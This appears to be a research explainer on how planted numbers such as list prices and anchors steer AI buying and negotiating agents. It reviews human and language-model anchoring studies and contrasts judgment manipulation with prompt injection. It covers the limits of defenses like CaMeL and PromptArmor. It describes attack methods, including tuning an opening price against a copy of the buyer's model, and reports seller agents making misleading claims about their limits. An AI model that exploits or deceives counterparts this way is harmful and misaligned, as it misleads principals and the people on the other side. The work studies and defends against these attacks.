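# How ordinary-looking numbers steer AI agents that negotiate, buy and allocate

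## What does it mean to steer an agent with a number?

AI agents are language models that take actions, such as making offers, placing orders or querying a database, on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists negotiating contracts and managing portfolios among their tasks. This work requires agents to read numbers, many of which come from people with a stake in the result. An asking price or a product score can change what an agent does even though it contains no instruction and looks like ordinary data.

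*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which a seller agent has a baby product with a list price of $34.99 and can talk to three buyer agents. One buyer bids $10.45. The seller replies with the list price, and the buyer then bids $18.00. Neither agent has broken a rule. The list price is genuine, sellers routinely quote list prices, and a buyer may raise its bid at any time.

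Buyers raise their bids in most negotiations, so one conversation cannot show that the list price caused the jump. Testing that requires running the same negotiation again with a different first price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with a camera. Buyers running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, paid $444.60 on average when the seller first asked for $550, and $432.10 when the seller first asked for $520. The buyer's principal would have paid $12.50 more for the same camera because the seller's first price was higher. Steering an agent with a number means changing its decision by changing a figure it reads.

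### What an agent reads

A language model takes text as input and continues it. It becomes an agent when a program around it carries out part of what it writes. In many negotiation experiments, the model writes a private thought, a message to the other side and an action in a fixed format, such as a bid of $9.95. The program in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) removes the thought and passes on the message and the action. The model then receives the other side's reply in the same form, including the price, and writes its next turn.

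The context is all the text the model has when it decides. It includes the principal's instructions, the conversation so far, and any web pages or files the agent has opened. If the agent needs an outside fact, such as the current price of steel, the model writes a request in a set format, known as a tool call. The program runs the search or database query and adds the answer, known as the tool result, to the context as more text alongside the principal's instructions.

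An agent's context can contain many numbers before anyone makes an offer. In one version of *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, the buyer's standing instructions include the highest price it may accept. A block about the product comes before these instructions and gives its title, category, a shortened description and three market price statistics derived from Amazon data. Every round then adds the state of the bargaining. In a real purchase, the price limit would come from the principal, the statistics from a data provider and the offers from the seller, and only the principal is sure to be on the buyer's side.

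Outsiders' numbers can enter in several places:

- Offers and counteroffers, which the other party to a negotiation chooses as it likes.
- Product pages, where the seller sets the list price, the crossed-out former price and the advertised discount.
- Search results, in which a marketplace decides which products and prices the agent sees first.
- Documents such as quotations, valuation reports or a proposed budget.
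- Messages from other agents, which may pass on an estimate or a score without any trace of where it came from.

A planted figure is a number that an interested party puts in one of these places to influence the decision. The number can be true. Planting one differs from prompt injection, where text hidden in data gets an agent to follow an outsider's instruction.

### Anchoring in people

Psychologists studied this kind of influence long before AI agents existed. An anchor is a number shown before a judgment that may pull the judgment toward it. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities that few would know, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true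 percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, and the participants had watched it spin, so the gap of 20 points could not have been sensible learning from evidence. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the gap to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from an initial value and stop adjusting too early.

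People can also produce the starting value themselves. In a second experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is only enough time for the first few multiplications, which give a larger result in the descending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups stayed far too close to their partial results.

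*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) describes a way to measure anchoring rather than only demonstrate it. A calibration group first estimated a set of uncertain quantities. The researchers then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as low and high anchors for other participants, so the anchors stayed within the range of what people had guessed on their own. Choosing anchors this way also let the researchers pool results across questions about very different quantities.

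Anchoring has replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four of the 1995 questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, as part of a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants. The anchoring effect was stronger than in the original study, while several other well-known psychological effects were weak or failed to replicate. The researchers also gave participants the anchoring information and asked for an estimate without first having them compare the quantity with the anchor. This is closer to what happens when a shopping agent sees a list price, because nobody asks it whether the product is worth more or less.

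### The anchoring index

The usual measure of the pull is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate after the high anchor − estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group sees the number 200 and gives a mean estimate of 430, while another sees 800 and gives a mean estimate of 520. The mean estimates differ by 90 and the anchors by 600, so the index is 90/600 = 0.15. This means that raising the anchor by 100 raises the mean estimate by 15.

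An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates lie as far apart as the anchors. The index can also exceed 1, or be negative if the estimates moved away from the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, it is 20/55, or about 0.36. For the length of the Mississippi, one of the 1995 questions, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles and the median estimates were 300 and 1,500, according to *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019). The index is therefore 1,200/1,930, or about 0.62. Vaccaro puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the indices for language models in her trial ranged from below 0 to above 1, depending on the set-up.

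If a third group estimates without any anchor, a separate index can be calculated for each anchor, as Zong and Guo (2022) also do in *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment*. If this group's estimate in the example is 450, the high anchor moved the estimate by 70 out of a possible 350, an index of 0.20. The low anchor moved it by 20 out of a possible 250, an index of 0.08. The combined index of 0.15 hides the high anchor's larger effect, which matters a good deal to a buyer who mainly meets high numbers. Indices from different papers are only roughly comparable because some researchers use medians and others use means, and a few extreme answers can make the two differ.

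The index doesn't measure accuracy. The Mississippi is about 2,320 miles long, so the people who saw the high anchor ended up closer to the truth than those who saw the low one. It also doesn't separate reasonable influence from unreasonable influence. Strictly speaking, the anchoring effect is only the part of the shift that goes beyond what the anchor's information justifies. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the answer, so the whole shift counts. But a list price is usually some guide to a product's value, so some movement toward it may be sensible.

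### From estimates to prices

Zong and Guo studied a situation closer to deciding what to pay than guessing the length of a river is. They had 240 visitors to a Huawei store in Chengdu try out virtual-reality glasses, a smart scale and wireless headphones. One third first judged whether each product cost more or less than a figure of about twice its real price, which for the glasses was 6,000 yuan. Another third did the same with about half the real price, and the rest saw no figure. The index was 0.78 for the glasses, 0.82 for the scale and 0.48 for the headphones. Shoppers could reasonably take the figure as a hint, so these values probably include some sensible inference. Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee protection from the effect either. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an index of 67 per cent among working real estate agents who estimated list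 prices.

The evidence is more mixed on willingness to pay, the most a person would give for something. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), business students first said whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, with real purchases at stake. Students with higher digits stated higher amounts. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tried a similar procedure with six products and found no significant effect for any of them. Field experiments with real payments have found weak effects or none.

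Yoon and colleagues tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They varied how the random number was generated, the cover story and the kind of participant, and found strong anchoring effects throughout, near the middle of the range that earlier studies had reported. None of these procedural differences explained the conflicting results, but the choice of anchors did matter. The effect is stronger when the anchors are within the range people would consider paying, and weaker when they are absurd. A seller who wants to influence a buyer would therefore do better with a high but believable price, and most of the prices an agent reads are of that kind.

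### What a price divides

How much a shifted price costs the principal depends on how much room there was to bargain. Each party has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept before walking away. For a seller this is often the cost of the product, though a firm offer from another customer would raise it. The zone of possible agreement is the range between the seller's reservation price and the buyer's. The surplus is the total gain from the deal, and the price divides it between the buyer and seller.

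In one bargain from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the product costs the seller $23.24 and the buyer can spend up to $56. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, so the zone of possible agreement is $32.76 wide, which is also the surplus. The buyer offers $25, the seller asks for $35, and they settle on the buyer's next offer of $30. The buyer gains $26.00 and the seller gains $6.76. Oh and colleagues score buyers partly by their share of the surplus, which is 79 per cent here. At a price of $45, the surplus would have been the same size, but $15 of it would have moved from the buyer to the seller, reducing the buyer's share to 34 per cent.

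A number can steer an agent without causing it to break any rule. The instructions in *TERMS-Bench* allow a buyer to accept an offer only if it is no higher than the buyer's reservation price. In the bargain above, $30, $45 and $55 all meet that condition. The limit protects the principal from a deal that is worse than no deal, but it doesn't determine how the surplus is divided, so an anchor can still influence the split.

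Not every agent has such a limit. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave its agents only a target price, the price a negotiator hopes for. The researchers calculated minimum and maximum acceptable prices to score the deals but did not show them to the agents.

A missing limit is most dangerous when there is no zone of possible agreement. Another buyer in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* had a budget of $17.64 for the baby product, which cost the seller $18.75. No price suits both of them, so that buyer should walk away. If the list price of $34.99 raised its bid to $19, the seller could accept at a small profit, and the buyer's principal would pay $1.36 over budget.

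## When should a number change an agent's decision, and when is that an error?

How much a number should change an agent's decision depends on what the agent can learn from it. The number may be irrelevant to the question, true but chosen to influence the agent, or false and presented as fact.

An agent should give no weight to a number that has no bearing on the question. The classic example is a number spun on a wheel of fortune, but a shopping agent sees many others, such as the stock number printed beside a price.

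A true number needs more care when an interested party chose it. A seller may quote an accurate list price only because it helps the sale. A sound reasoner uses such a number but allows for the seller's motive. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, take a formal model of this allowance from cognitive science. The speaker in the model chooses words by their likely effect on a joint reward:

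joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener infers the product's quality from the recommendation. A selfish speaker who earns a commission would recommend the product whether or not it was good, so the listener learns little from the recommendation.

Older models made this allowance well in short scenarios that stated the speaker's relationship to the listener and the size of the commission. GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.91 with the formal model's. But when Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two other models 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, no correlation exceeded 0.2. The models had rated each channel's trustworthiness and incentives themselves, but their judgments of the products barely reflected those ratings.

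An agent should give a number no weight once it knows the number is false, but it often has no way to know. It can only consider how reliable the source has been, compare the number with other evidence, and check it when the stakes justify the effort. An agent that relies on a forged figure from a normally accurate database may reason well and still lose money. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) likewise judges a language model's change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct.

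Agents are often less careful than this. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked them whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models passed on between 62 and 98 per cent of the documents. Some of that trust was reasonable, since they had no evidence against the documents. When he added a sentence refuting the document, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 62 to 15 per cent, but Cohere's Command R+ still passed on 77 per cent. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports that neutral-sounding content misled agents more than overtly persuasive content did. A price in a table is also neutral in tone, so a false one may mislead agents in the same way.

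### A worked example

Suppose an agent is buying a camera. From past sales, it estimates that the camera is worth $400, with a standard deviation of $50, so it sees roughly a two-thirds chance that the true value is between $350 and $450. The seller's list price is $520. Sellers often know things about a product that buyers don't, so the list price is rough evidence of the camera's value. Suppose list prices scatter around true values with a standard deviation of $100.

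Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives an exact answer if both uncertainties follow a bell curve. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the list price, and the less certain of the two gets less weight:

weight on the list price = 50² ÷ (50² + 100²) = 2,500 ÷ 12,500 = 0.2

new estimate = 400 + 0.2 × (520 − 400) = 424

Suppose the agent knows that sellers in this market pad their list prices by 25 per cent. It should first remove the padding, which turns $520 into $416. With the same standard deviation, the new estimate is 400 + 0.2 × (416 − 400), or about $403. If a random number generator produced the $520, the weight is zero and the estimate stays at $400.

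An agent whose estimate rose to $450 would be wrong in all three cases, but by different amounts:

| What the agent knows about the $520 | Justified estimate | Error at $450 |
|---|---|---|
| An honest but rough guide to value | $424 | $26 |
| Padded by 25 per cent | about $403 | about $47 |
| Random | $400 | $50 |

If the seller would settle for $410, the agent should buy when the list price is a reliable guide and decline in the other two cases.

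In the example, raising an honest list price by $100 should raise the estimate by $20, so the justified anchoring index is 0.2 for the honest price, compared with 0.16 for the padded price and 0 for the random number. For the Gemini buyers in the camera experiment by Oh and colleagues, the index works out to about 0.42. This is above 0.2 but doesn't prove that the buyers made a mistake, because real asking prices may be better evidence than the example assumes, and what a buyer pays also depends on the price it predicts the seller will accept.

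The answer depends on how reliable we assume the list price is. If list prices had a standard deviation of $50 instead of $100, the weight would be 0.5 and the justified estimate would be $460. An agent at $450 would then have moved too little.

### Moving too little is also an error

An agent that ignored every number from a seller would be immune to anchors, but it would also lose useful evidence. *BASIL* (2025) measures both overreaction and underreaction by comparing a model's revised belief with the one Bayes' rule gives. Social pressure increased the error in models that already revised their beliefs too much and usually reduced it, though only by accident, in models that revised them too little.

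It seems hard to make a model resist bad influence without also making it less open to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues added a claim to factual multiple-choice questions and recorded how often models adopted it. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 27 per cent when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5's rates were 78 and 98 per cent. In half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the claim supported the correct answer, so Opus 5 was also rejecting useful corrections. Instructions meant to reduce deference to the user made models less likely to adopt claims from either the user or the trusted source.

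*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses signal detection theory to describe the difference. An agent's sensitivity is its ability to tell a user who is right from one who is wrong, while its response bias is its general readiness to concede. A buying agent that concedes less to everyone has only changed its response bias. To make better purchases overall, it needs to distinguish informative prices from uninformative ones.

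### Judgment manipulation and prompt injection

Most research on agent security has dealt with prompt injection. Schlichtkrull shows how closely an attack without instructions can resemble it. Two websites might both sell an airline ticket for £100. One includes an instruction for the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other offers to refund 90 per cent of the price after three days. The wording of that offer would be the same whether it was a genuine, excellent deal or a fraud.

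Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, distinguish prompt injection from what they call judgment manipulation. In prompt injection, the agent mistakes data for a command. For example, an email ordering it to forward all files enters the same context as the user's request to summarize the inbox, and the agent obeys the email. In judgment manipulation, the agent correctly treats the data as information it needs for a decision, but the data distorts that decision. One of their examples is a product review that leads a shopping agent to misjudge quality. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, a Google DeepMind paper on traps for agents also lists attacks on an agent's reasoning separately from attacks on its perception and its actions.

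Judgment integrity is the property that judgment manipulation violates. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data the agent must read, and J(q, d) the resulting decision, such as a ranking or a purchase. Let δ be content that someone adds to the data, and write d ⊕ δ for the data with that addition. Qu and colleagues call δ task-irrelevant if it does not change the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Judgment integrity requires that for every task-irrelevant δ,

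J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

An agent buying a camera should make the same purchase whether or not a random number appears on the product page. Language models can give different answers to the same text, so a test has to compare results over many runs with and without the number.

### Why existing defenses leave judgment exposed

Qu and colleagues compared the designs of 11 defense systems and found that none guarantees judgment integrity. Five protect it partially and six do not address it.

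The strongest of these systems control tool calls. CaMeL, for example, plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so nothing on a web page can add a call. It also tracks where data goes, which can stop an agent from sending a password to a stranger. Qu and colleagues credit it with full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but no protection for the agent's judgment.

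Suppose the principal asks for the best camera under $600. The agent searches, reads the product pages and compares the cameras, but a planted list price makes a mediocre one look like a bargain, and the agent orders it for $560. Every tool call was part of the plan, and the agent stayed within budget and bought from a legitimate shop. A system that checks tool calls has nothing to block, because the planted price changed only which camera the agent preferred.

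Other designs have the same gap. TaskShield checks whether each tool call serves the user's goal, and buying a camera passes that check when the user wants one. NemoClaw runs the agent in a restricted environment, which limits the damage from malicious software but doesn't change how the agent weighs a price. The five systems with partial protection try to detect or remove suspicious content, or apply rules about behavior. PromptArmor, for example, uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions, but a price alone contains no instruction to delete.

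Detectors also struggle when the wording looks normal. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which claimed an authorization the user had never given. The detector Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recognizing the bad email required knowing what the user had authorized, which the email could not show. Similarly, a detector can't tell from the figure "$520" alone whether the seller padded it.

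Keeping the agent away from outside data would solve the problem but make the agent useless for many tasks. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to get the amount from the bill. When an agent ranks products or judges offers, the untrusted data is likewise the evidence for its decision. Schlichtkrull calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug" for this reason.

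### Which content is irrelevant?

The condition for judgment integrity works well for a number from a wheel of fortune, because everyone agrees that the number is irrelevant, but it is much harder to apply to the numbers that sellers use.

An inflated but genuine asking price is one example. A $520 price tag doesn't change what a camera is worth, so if the correct answer is the camera's actual value, the tag is irrelevant and the agent should ignore it. But a correct reasoner who sees the tag raises its estimate from $400 to $424. If the correct answer is the best conclusion from the available evidence, the tag is relevant and the condition doesn't limit its influence, even if an agent raises its estimate to $500.

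An example from Qu and colleagues has the same ambiguity. A paper under review includes the claim that leading experts widely regard it as the best work in its field. Qu and colleagues count this claim as irrelevant because it adds nothing to the paper's technical contribution. But if the experts really had said so, a sensible reviewer might give that some weight.

Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support available at the time, which favors the second reading. Under that reading, a decision should move only as far as the evidence justifies, so a random number should not move it at all. This is a better standard for prices, but it requires an estimate of how reliable list prices are, and a seller and a buyer would disagree about that.

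A real comparable sale can still mislead a buyer if it is unrepresentative. Suppose the seller knows of five recent sales of the same camera and mentions only the highest, at $520. That sale is relevant, but the buyer is misled by the omission of the other four, which a condition about added content doesn't cover.

A buyer who knew that the seller had reported the highest of five sales could correct for it. If sale prices scatter around the camera's value with a standard deviation of $100, the highest of five averages about $116 above that value, so the $520 sale suggests the camera is worth about $404. A buyer who doesn't know how many sales the seller left out could adopt what *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) calls the skeptical belief, which assumes the worst about everything the seller did not disclose. This protects the buyer against selective disclosure but is unfair to a seller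 who had only one sale to report.

How much a seller's stated lowest price should influence a buyer depends on how often other sellers mean what they say. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) imagines a seller who says $90,000 is the lowest price he will accept for a house, although he would take $80,000. If every seller says something like this whatever their real limit, the statement carries no information and the buyer should ignore it. If half the sellers who say it mean it and the other half would take $80,000, an offer of $82,000 has an even chance of success.

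Experiments with language models suggest that a plain offer can influence a negotiation more than a bluff does. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents bargain over groceries such as a bag of rice. In one condition, the seller knew both sides' reservation prices, while the buyer knew only its own and the range in which the seller's lay. Buyers captured between 58 and 70 per cent of the surplus across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, although game theory predicts that the informed seller should do better. The sellers often made misleading claims about their limits, but did not get better prices by doing so. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the sellers moved toward the buyers' low offers, which contained no claim for a seller to doubt.

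These sellers already knew the buyer's limit, so a low offer gave them no new information about it. Conceding toward that offer therefore looks like anchoring. But the buyer did not know the seller's limit and might have held out for a very low price, so some concession could have been sensible. Varying only the first offer would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

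Qu and colleagues anticipate the complaints that judgment integrity is too vague and too strong. They reply that it is an ideal against which to measure defenses, much as formal verification is a standard few large programs meet. That is a good reason to have the concept, but testers can't use it to determine which numbers count as irrelevant. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using numbers that plainly carry no information, or by telling the model exactly where a number came from.

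### Where hard bargaining ends

Whether an agent made an error is a separate question from whether the other party tried to manipulate it. The number on the wheel of fortune skewed people's answers even though no seller was trying to cheat them, and a seller who does try to manipulate a careful buyer may fail.

An agent can bargain hard without making a false statement. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the best-performing sellers opened far above their cost, made measured concessions over several rounds, and still closed nearly all their deals. Opening high is a familiar tactic, and a buyer who expects it can discount the first price, as in the example with 25 per cent padding.

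Bluffs are more controversial. Carson accepts that the house seller's statement is a lie by standard definitions, but argues that those definitions are wrong and that this kind of bluffing is typically not lying. Another defense is that negotiation is like a game whose players consent to rules that allow deception. Critics answer that deceiving someone about a reservation price is regrettable even when it is common. Consent also requires both sides to know the rules, and a person who sends an agent to buy a camera may not know that the agent is negotiating under them.

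A number's truth doesn't settle whether it should change a decision, because people can manipulate each other without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging and making someone doubt their own judgment among tactics that could reasonably count as manipulation. Selective evidence, such as the single high sale, can influence a person through their reasoning rather than by bypassing it. Openness isn't a reliable test either, because the wheel of fortune influenced people who had watched it spin.

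The most influential philosophical account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains that, on this account, the manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper disputes the account, but the account fits numeric steering well because it depends on the seller's intent. Suppose two sellers each open at $520 for a camera. One hopes to get that price and expects the buyer to bargain. The other tried hundreds of opening prices on a copy of the buyer's model and chose $520 because it raised the final payment the most, although the number gives no information about the camera. On this account, only the second seller is manipulating the buyer, yet the buyer's agent receives the same offer from both.

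## How far do irrelevant numbers move language models, and why?

A number from a random number generator carries no information about a fact, so any effect it has on a model's estimate is anchoring in the strict sense. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this effect in five models with 50 factual questions. Each question had two anchors, the true value multiplied by 1.5 and the true value divided by 1.5, so a true value of 60 would give anchors of 90 and 40.

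The models saw the same two numbers in two types of prompt. One type presented the number as the output of an unrelated random number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. The other attributed the number to a reliable reference source. The models also answered every question without an anchor. Each answer came from a separate call with no memory of the others, and the models could not use tools or search the web.

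Because the anchors differ from the truth by a fixed ratio, Jhang calculates the anchoring index from natural logarithms:

index = [ln(estimate after the high anchor) − ln(estimate after the low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

On this scale, 90 and 40 are equally far from 60. If a model answered 63 after the high anchor and 57 after the low one, the index would be ln(63/57) ÷ ln(90/40) = 0.100/0.811 ≈ 0.12. Values of 0 and 1 mean the same as on the ordinary index.

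When the number was random and the model gave a single direct answer, the small open model Qwen3-8B had a mean index of about 0.95. Its estimates after the high anchor were typically 2.15 times those after the low one, while the anchors differed by a factor of 2.25. OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of about 0.04, meaning its estimates after the two anchors differed by 3 per cent. The indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. Size may not fully explain the gap, because Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode switched off.

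Jhang defines source selectivity as the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random generator. A careful reasoner who doesn't know the answer should have an index near 0 for the random number and a clearly higher one for the reliable source. Because Qwen3-8B's index for the random number was 0.95, its selectivity could not have been much above 0.05 without its answers overshooting the reliable source's anchors. AnchorBench (Borjigin et al., 2026) also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and, as Jhang describes it, compares them across different pathways in the prompt.

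### Why a known answer hides anchoring

A question cannot reveal anchoring in a model that has already learned the answer. If the prompt contains 549 in one call and 244 in another, the model will still output 366 as the number of days in a leap year. Its anchoring index on that question is 0, but irrelevant numbers might easily shift the same model's estimate of a used camera's price.

The formula for the camera example explains why. If an agent knows the answer exactly, its estimate has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula gives an outside figure no weight, however honest the source. A model that knew the answers to Jhang's questions was therefore right to ignore the "reliable" figures too, especially as they were all wrong by a factor of 1.5.

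Jhang used a separate set of practice questions to check whether the models already knew the answers. This check flagged GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Jhang reported their anchoring results without the planned significance tests. Jhang did run the tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and found no anchoring effect reliably above zero. This is better evidence of resistance to anchoring than GPT-6.1 Sol's small index, although 50 questions can't rule out a small effect.

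### Questions that models could not answer from memory

For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions chosen so that common models would not already know the answers. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and people filtered them. In 60 of them, the model first compares the quantity with an anchor, such as by saying whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gives its own estimate. The other 40 begin with an unrelated statement, such as that a slot machine stopped on 114, followed by a question about a pelican's weight in kilograms.

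The researchers asked most models each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors gave significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. For the unrelated statements, they required a significant difference from the answers without an anchor and an average relative change of more than 0.2. By these criteria, the 11 models were anchored on between 22 and 61 per cent of all questions. Five of them show the pattern:

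| Model | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The larger models and those that reason before answering did better, mostly because the slot machine's number influenced them less. They improved much less on comparison questions. A model might reasonably treat the comparison as a hint, because someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably has a reason for choosing that figure. That reasoning doesn't apply to a number from a slot machine. But the two columns use different thresholds, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

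Both measures can also count things that are not anchoring. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index, so an estimate that moves away from the anchor counts the same as one that moves toward it. The relative change includes ordinary randomness in the answers. Suppose a model estimates a pelican's weight at 5 kilograms half the time and 10 kilograms the other half, regardless of the anchor. Pairing its answers at random gives an average relative change of 0.375 before any trimming of extreme values, well above the threshold. Only the significance test prevents the question from counting as anchored.

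Jhang took 30 of the 50 questions from SynAnchors. Newer models still failed the screening for known answers, which suggests that unfamiliar questions soon become familiar to new models.

### Confidence and accuracy

A language model's resistance to anchors seems to depend on how confident it is in its answer rather than whether the answer is right, as Owusu and Feldman reported in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* in July 2026. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), the earlier paper found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

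Confidence here means how strongly the model's probabilities favor its current answer. One model might put 90 per cent on a wrong answer, while another might spread its probability over five answers, with the correct one slightly ahead. A small shift in probabilities can change the second model's answer but not the first's.

An uncertain model should give more weight to good evidence, but it is making a mistake if it follows a random number. Confidence prevents that mistake without making the model better at judging sources. A buying agent that was sure of an outdated price would resist both a seller's inflated figure and the correct current price. Its accuracy on a price quiz would not show which products a seller could mislead it about.

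### Shifts in the model's probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program picks one using these probabilities. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) read the probabilities directly instead of collecting answers.

In one prompt, Valencia-Clavijo told the model that a spinner had stopped at 10, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than 10, and then asked it to guess the percentage. Valencia-Clavijo calculated how likely the model was to continue with each whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the 101 probabilities to sum to 1, and used them as weights to average the answers. Valencia-Clavijo then repeated the procedure with 65 in place of 10 and compared the two averages.

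This method can detect shifts that we would miss if we recorded only the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the answers 20, 30 and 40, for an average of 29. If a high anchor changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average rises to 31, but the most likely answer is still 30.

Valencia-Clavijo tested six small and mostly old models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. Higher anchors usually raised the average answer, and the median shift across models was 7.17 percentage points. The anchors were 55 points apart, so the anchoring index was about 0.13. The same anchors shifted the answers of Tversky and Kahneman's participants by 20 points, though on only one question, compared with five for the models. Results varied considerably across the models, and Llama-2-7B's answers sometimes shifted in the opposite direction.

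The study also tried to measure how much the anchor contributed compared with the rest of the prompt. Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts, one of them the anchor, and ran all 16 combinations. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to a combination of the other parts. This value often did not match the shift in the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, the high anchor usually raised the estimate but usually had a smaller Banzhaf value than the low anchor.

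This disagreement can arise because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers, so an anchor that made every percentage more likely would score highly without moving the estimate up or down. Some of the 16 combinations are also odd fragments, such as a sentence about a spinner with no number at the end. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the model's internal workings. The method requires access to the output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

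### Which activations carry the anchor

Researchers look inside a model by changing its intermediate calculations and observing what happens to the answer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's activation, which is a list of numbers. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

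Activation patching tests whether a particular activation matters. Huang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, using ten questions on which the model had already shown anchoring. The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted version of the prompt, which changes the answer.
3. Run the corrupted version again, but put one stored activation back in its place.

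If that single replacement moves the result back toward the original answer, the activation carries information on which the answer depends.

Restoring the activations at the anchor, or at the words "higher" and "lower", affected the answer only in layers before the middle of the model, and no more than restoring them at the words naming the subject of the question. The model's own reply to the comparison had little effect, so on these questions the model does not seem to have chosen an estimate to stay consistent with having said "higher". Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it arises early in the computation.

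Ten questions and one model are a narrow basis for that conclusion, particularly since the researchers picked questions on which anchoring had occurred. Also, patching shows where information passes through a model but not what the model does with it.

Huang and colleagues also found that the anchor appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on questions where the model showed little anchoring. They suggest that other information dilutes the anchor as the model reasons. But it is equally possible that the model had better evidence on some questions from the start, and so neither mentioned nor followed the anchor.

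### Tracing the pathways

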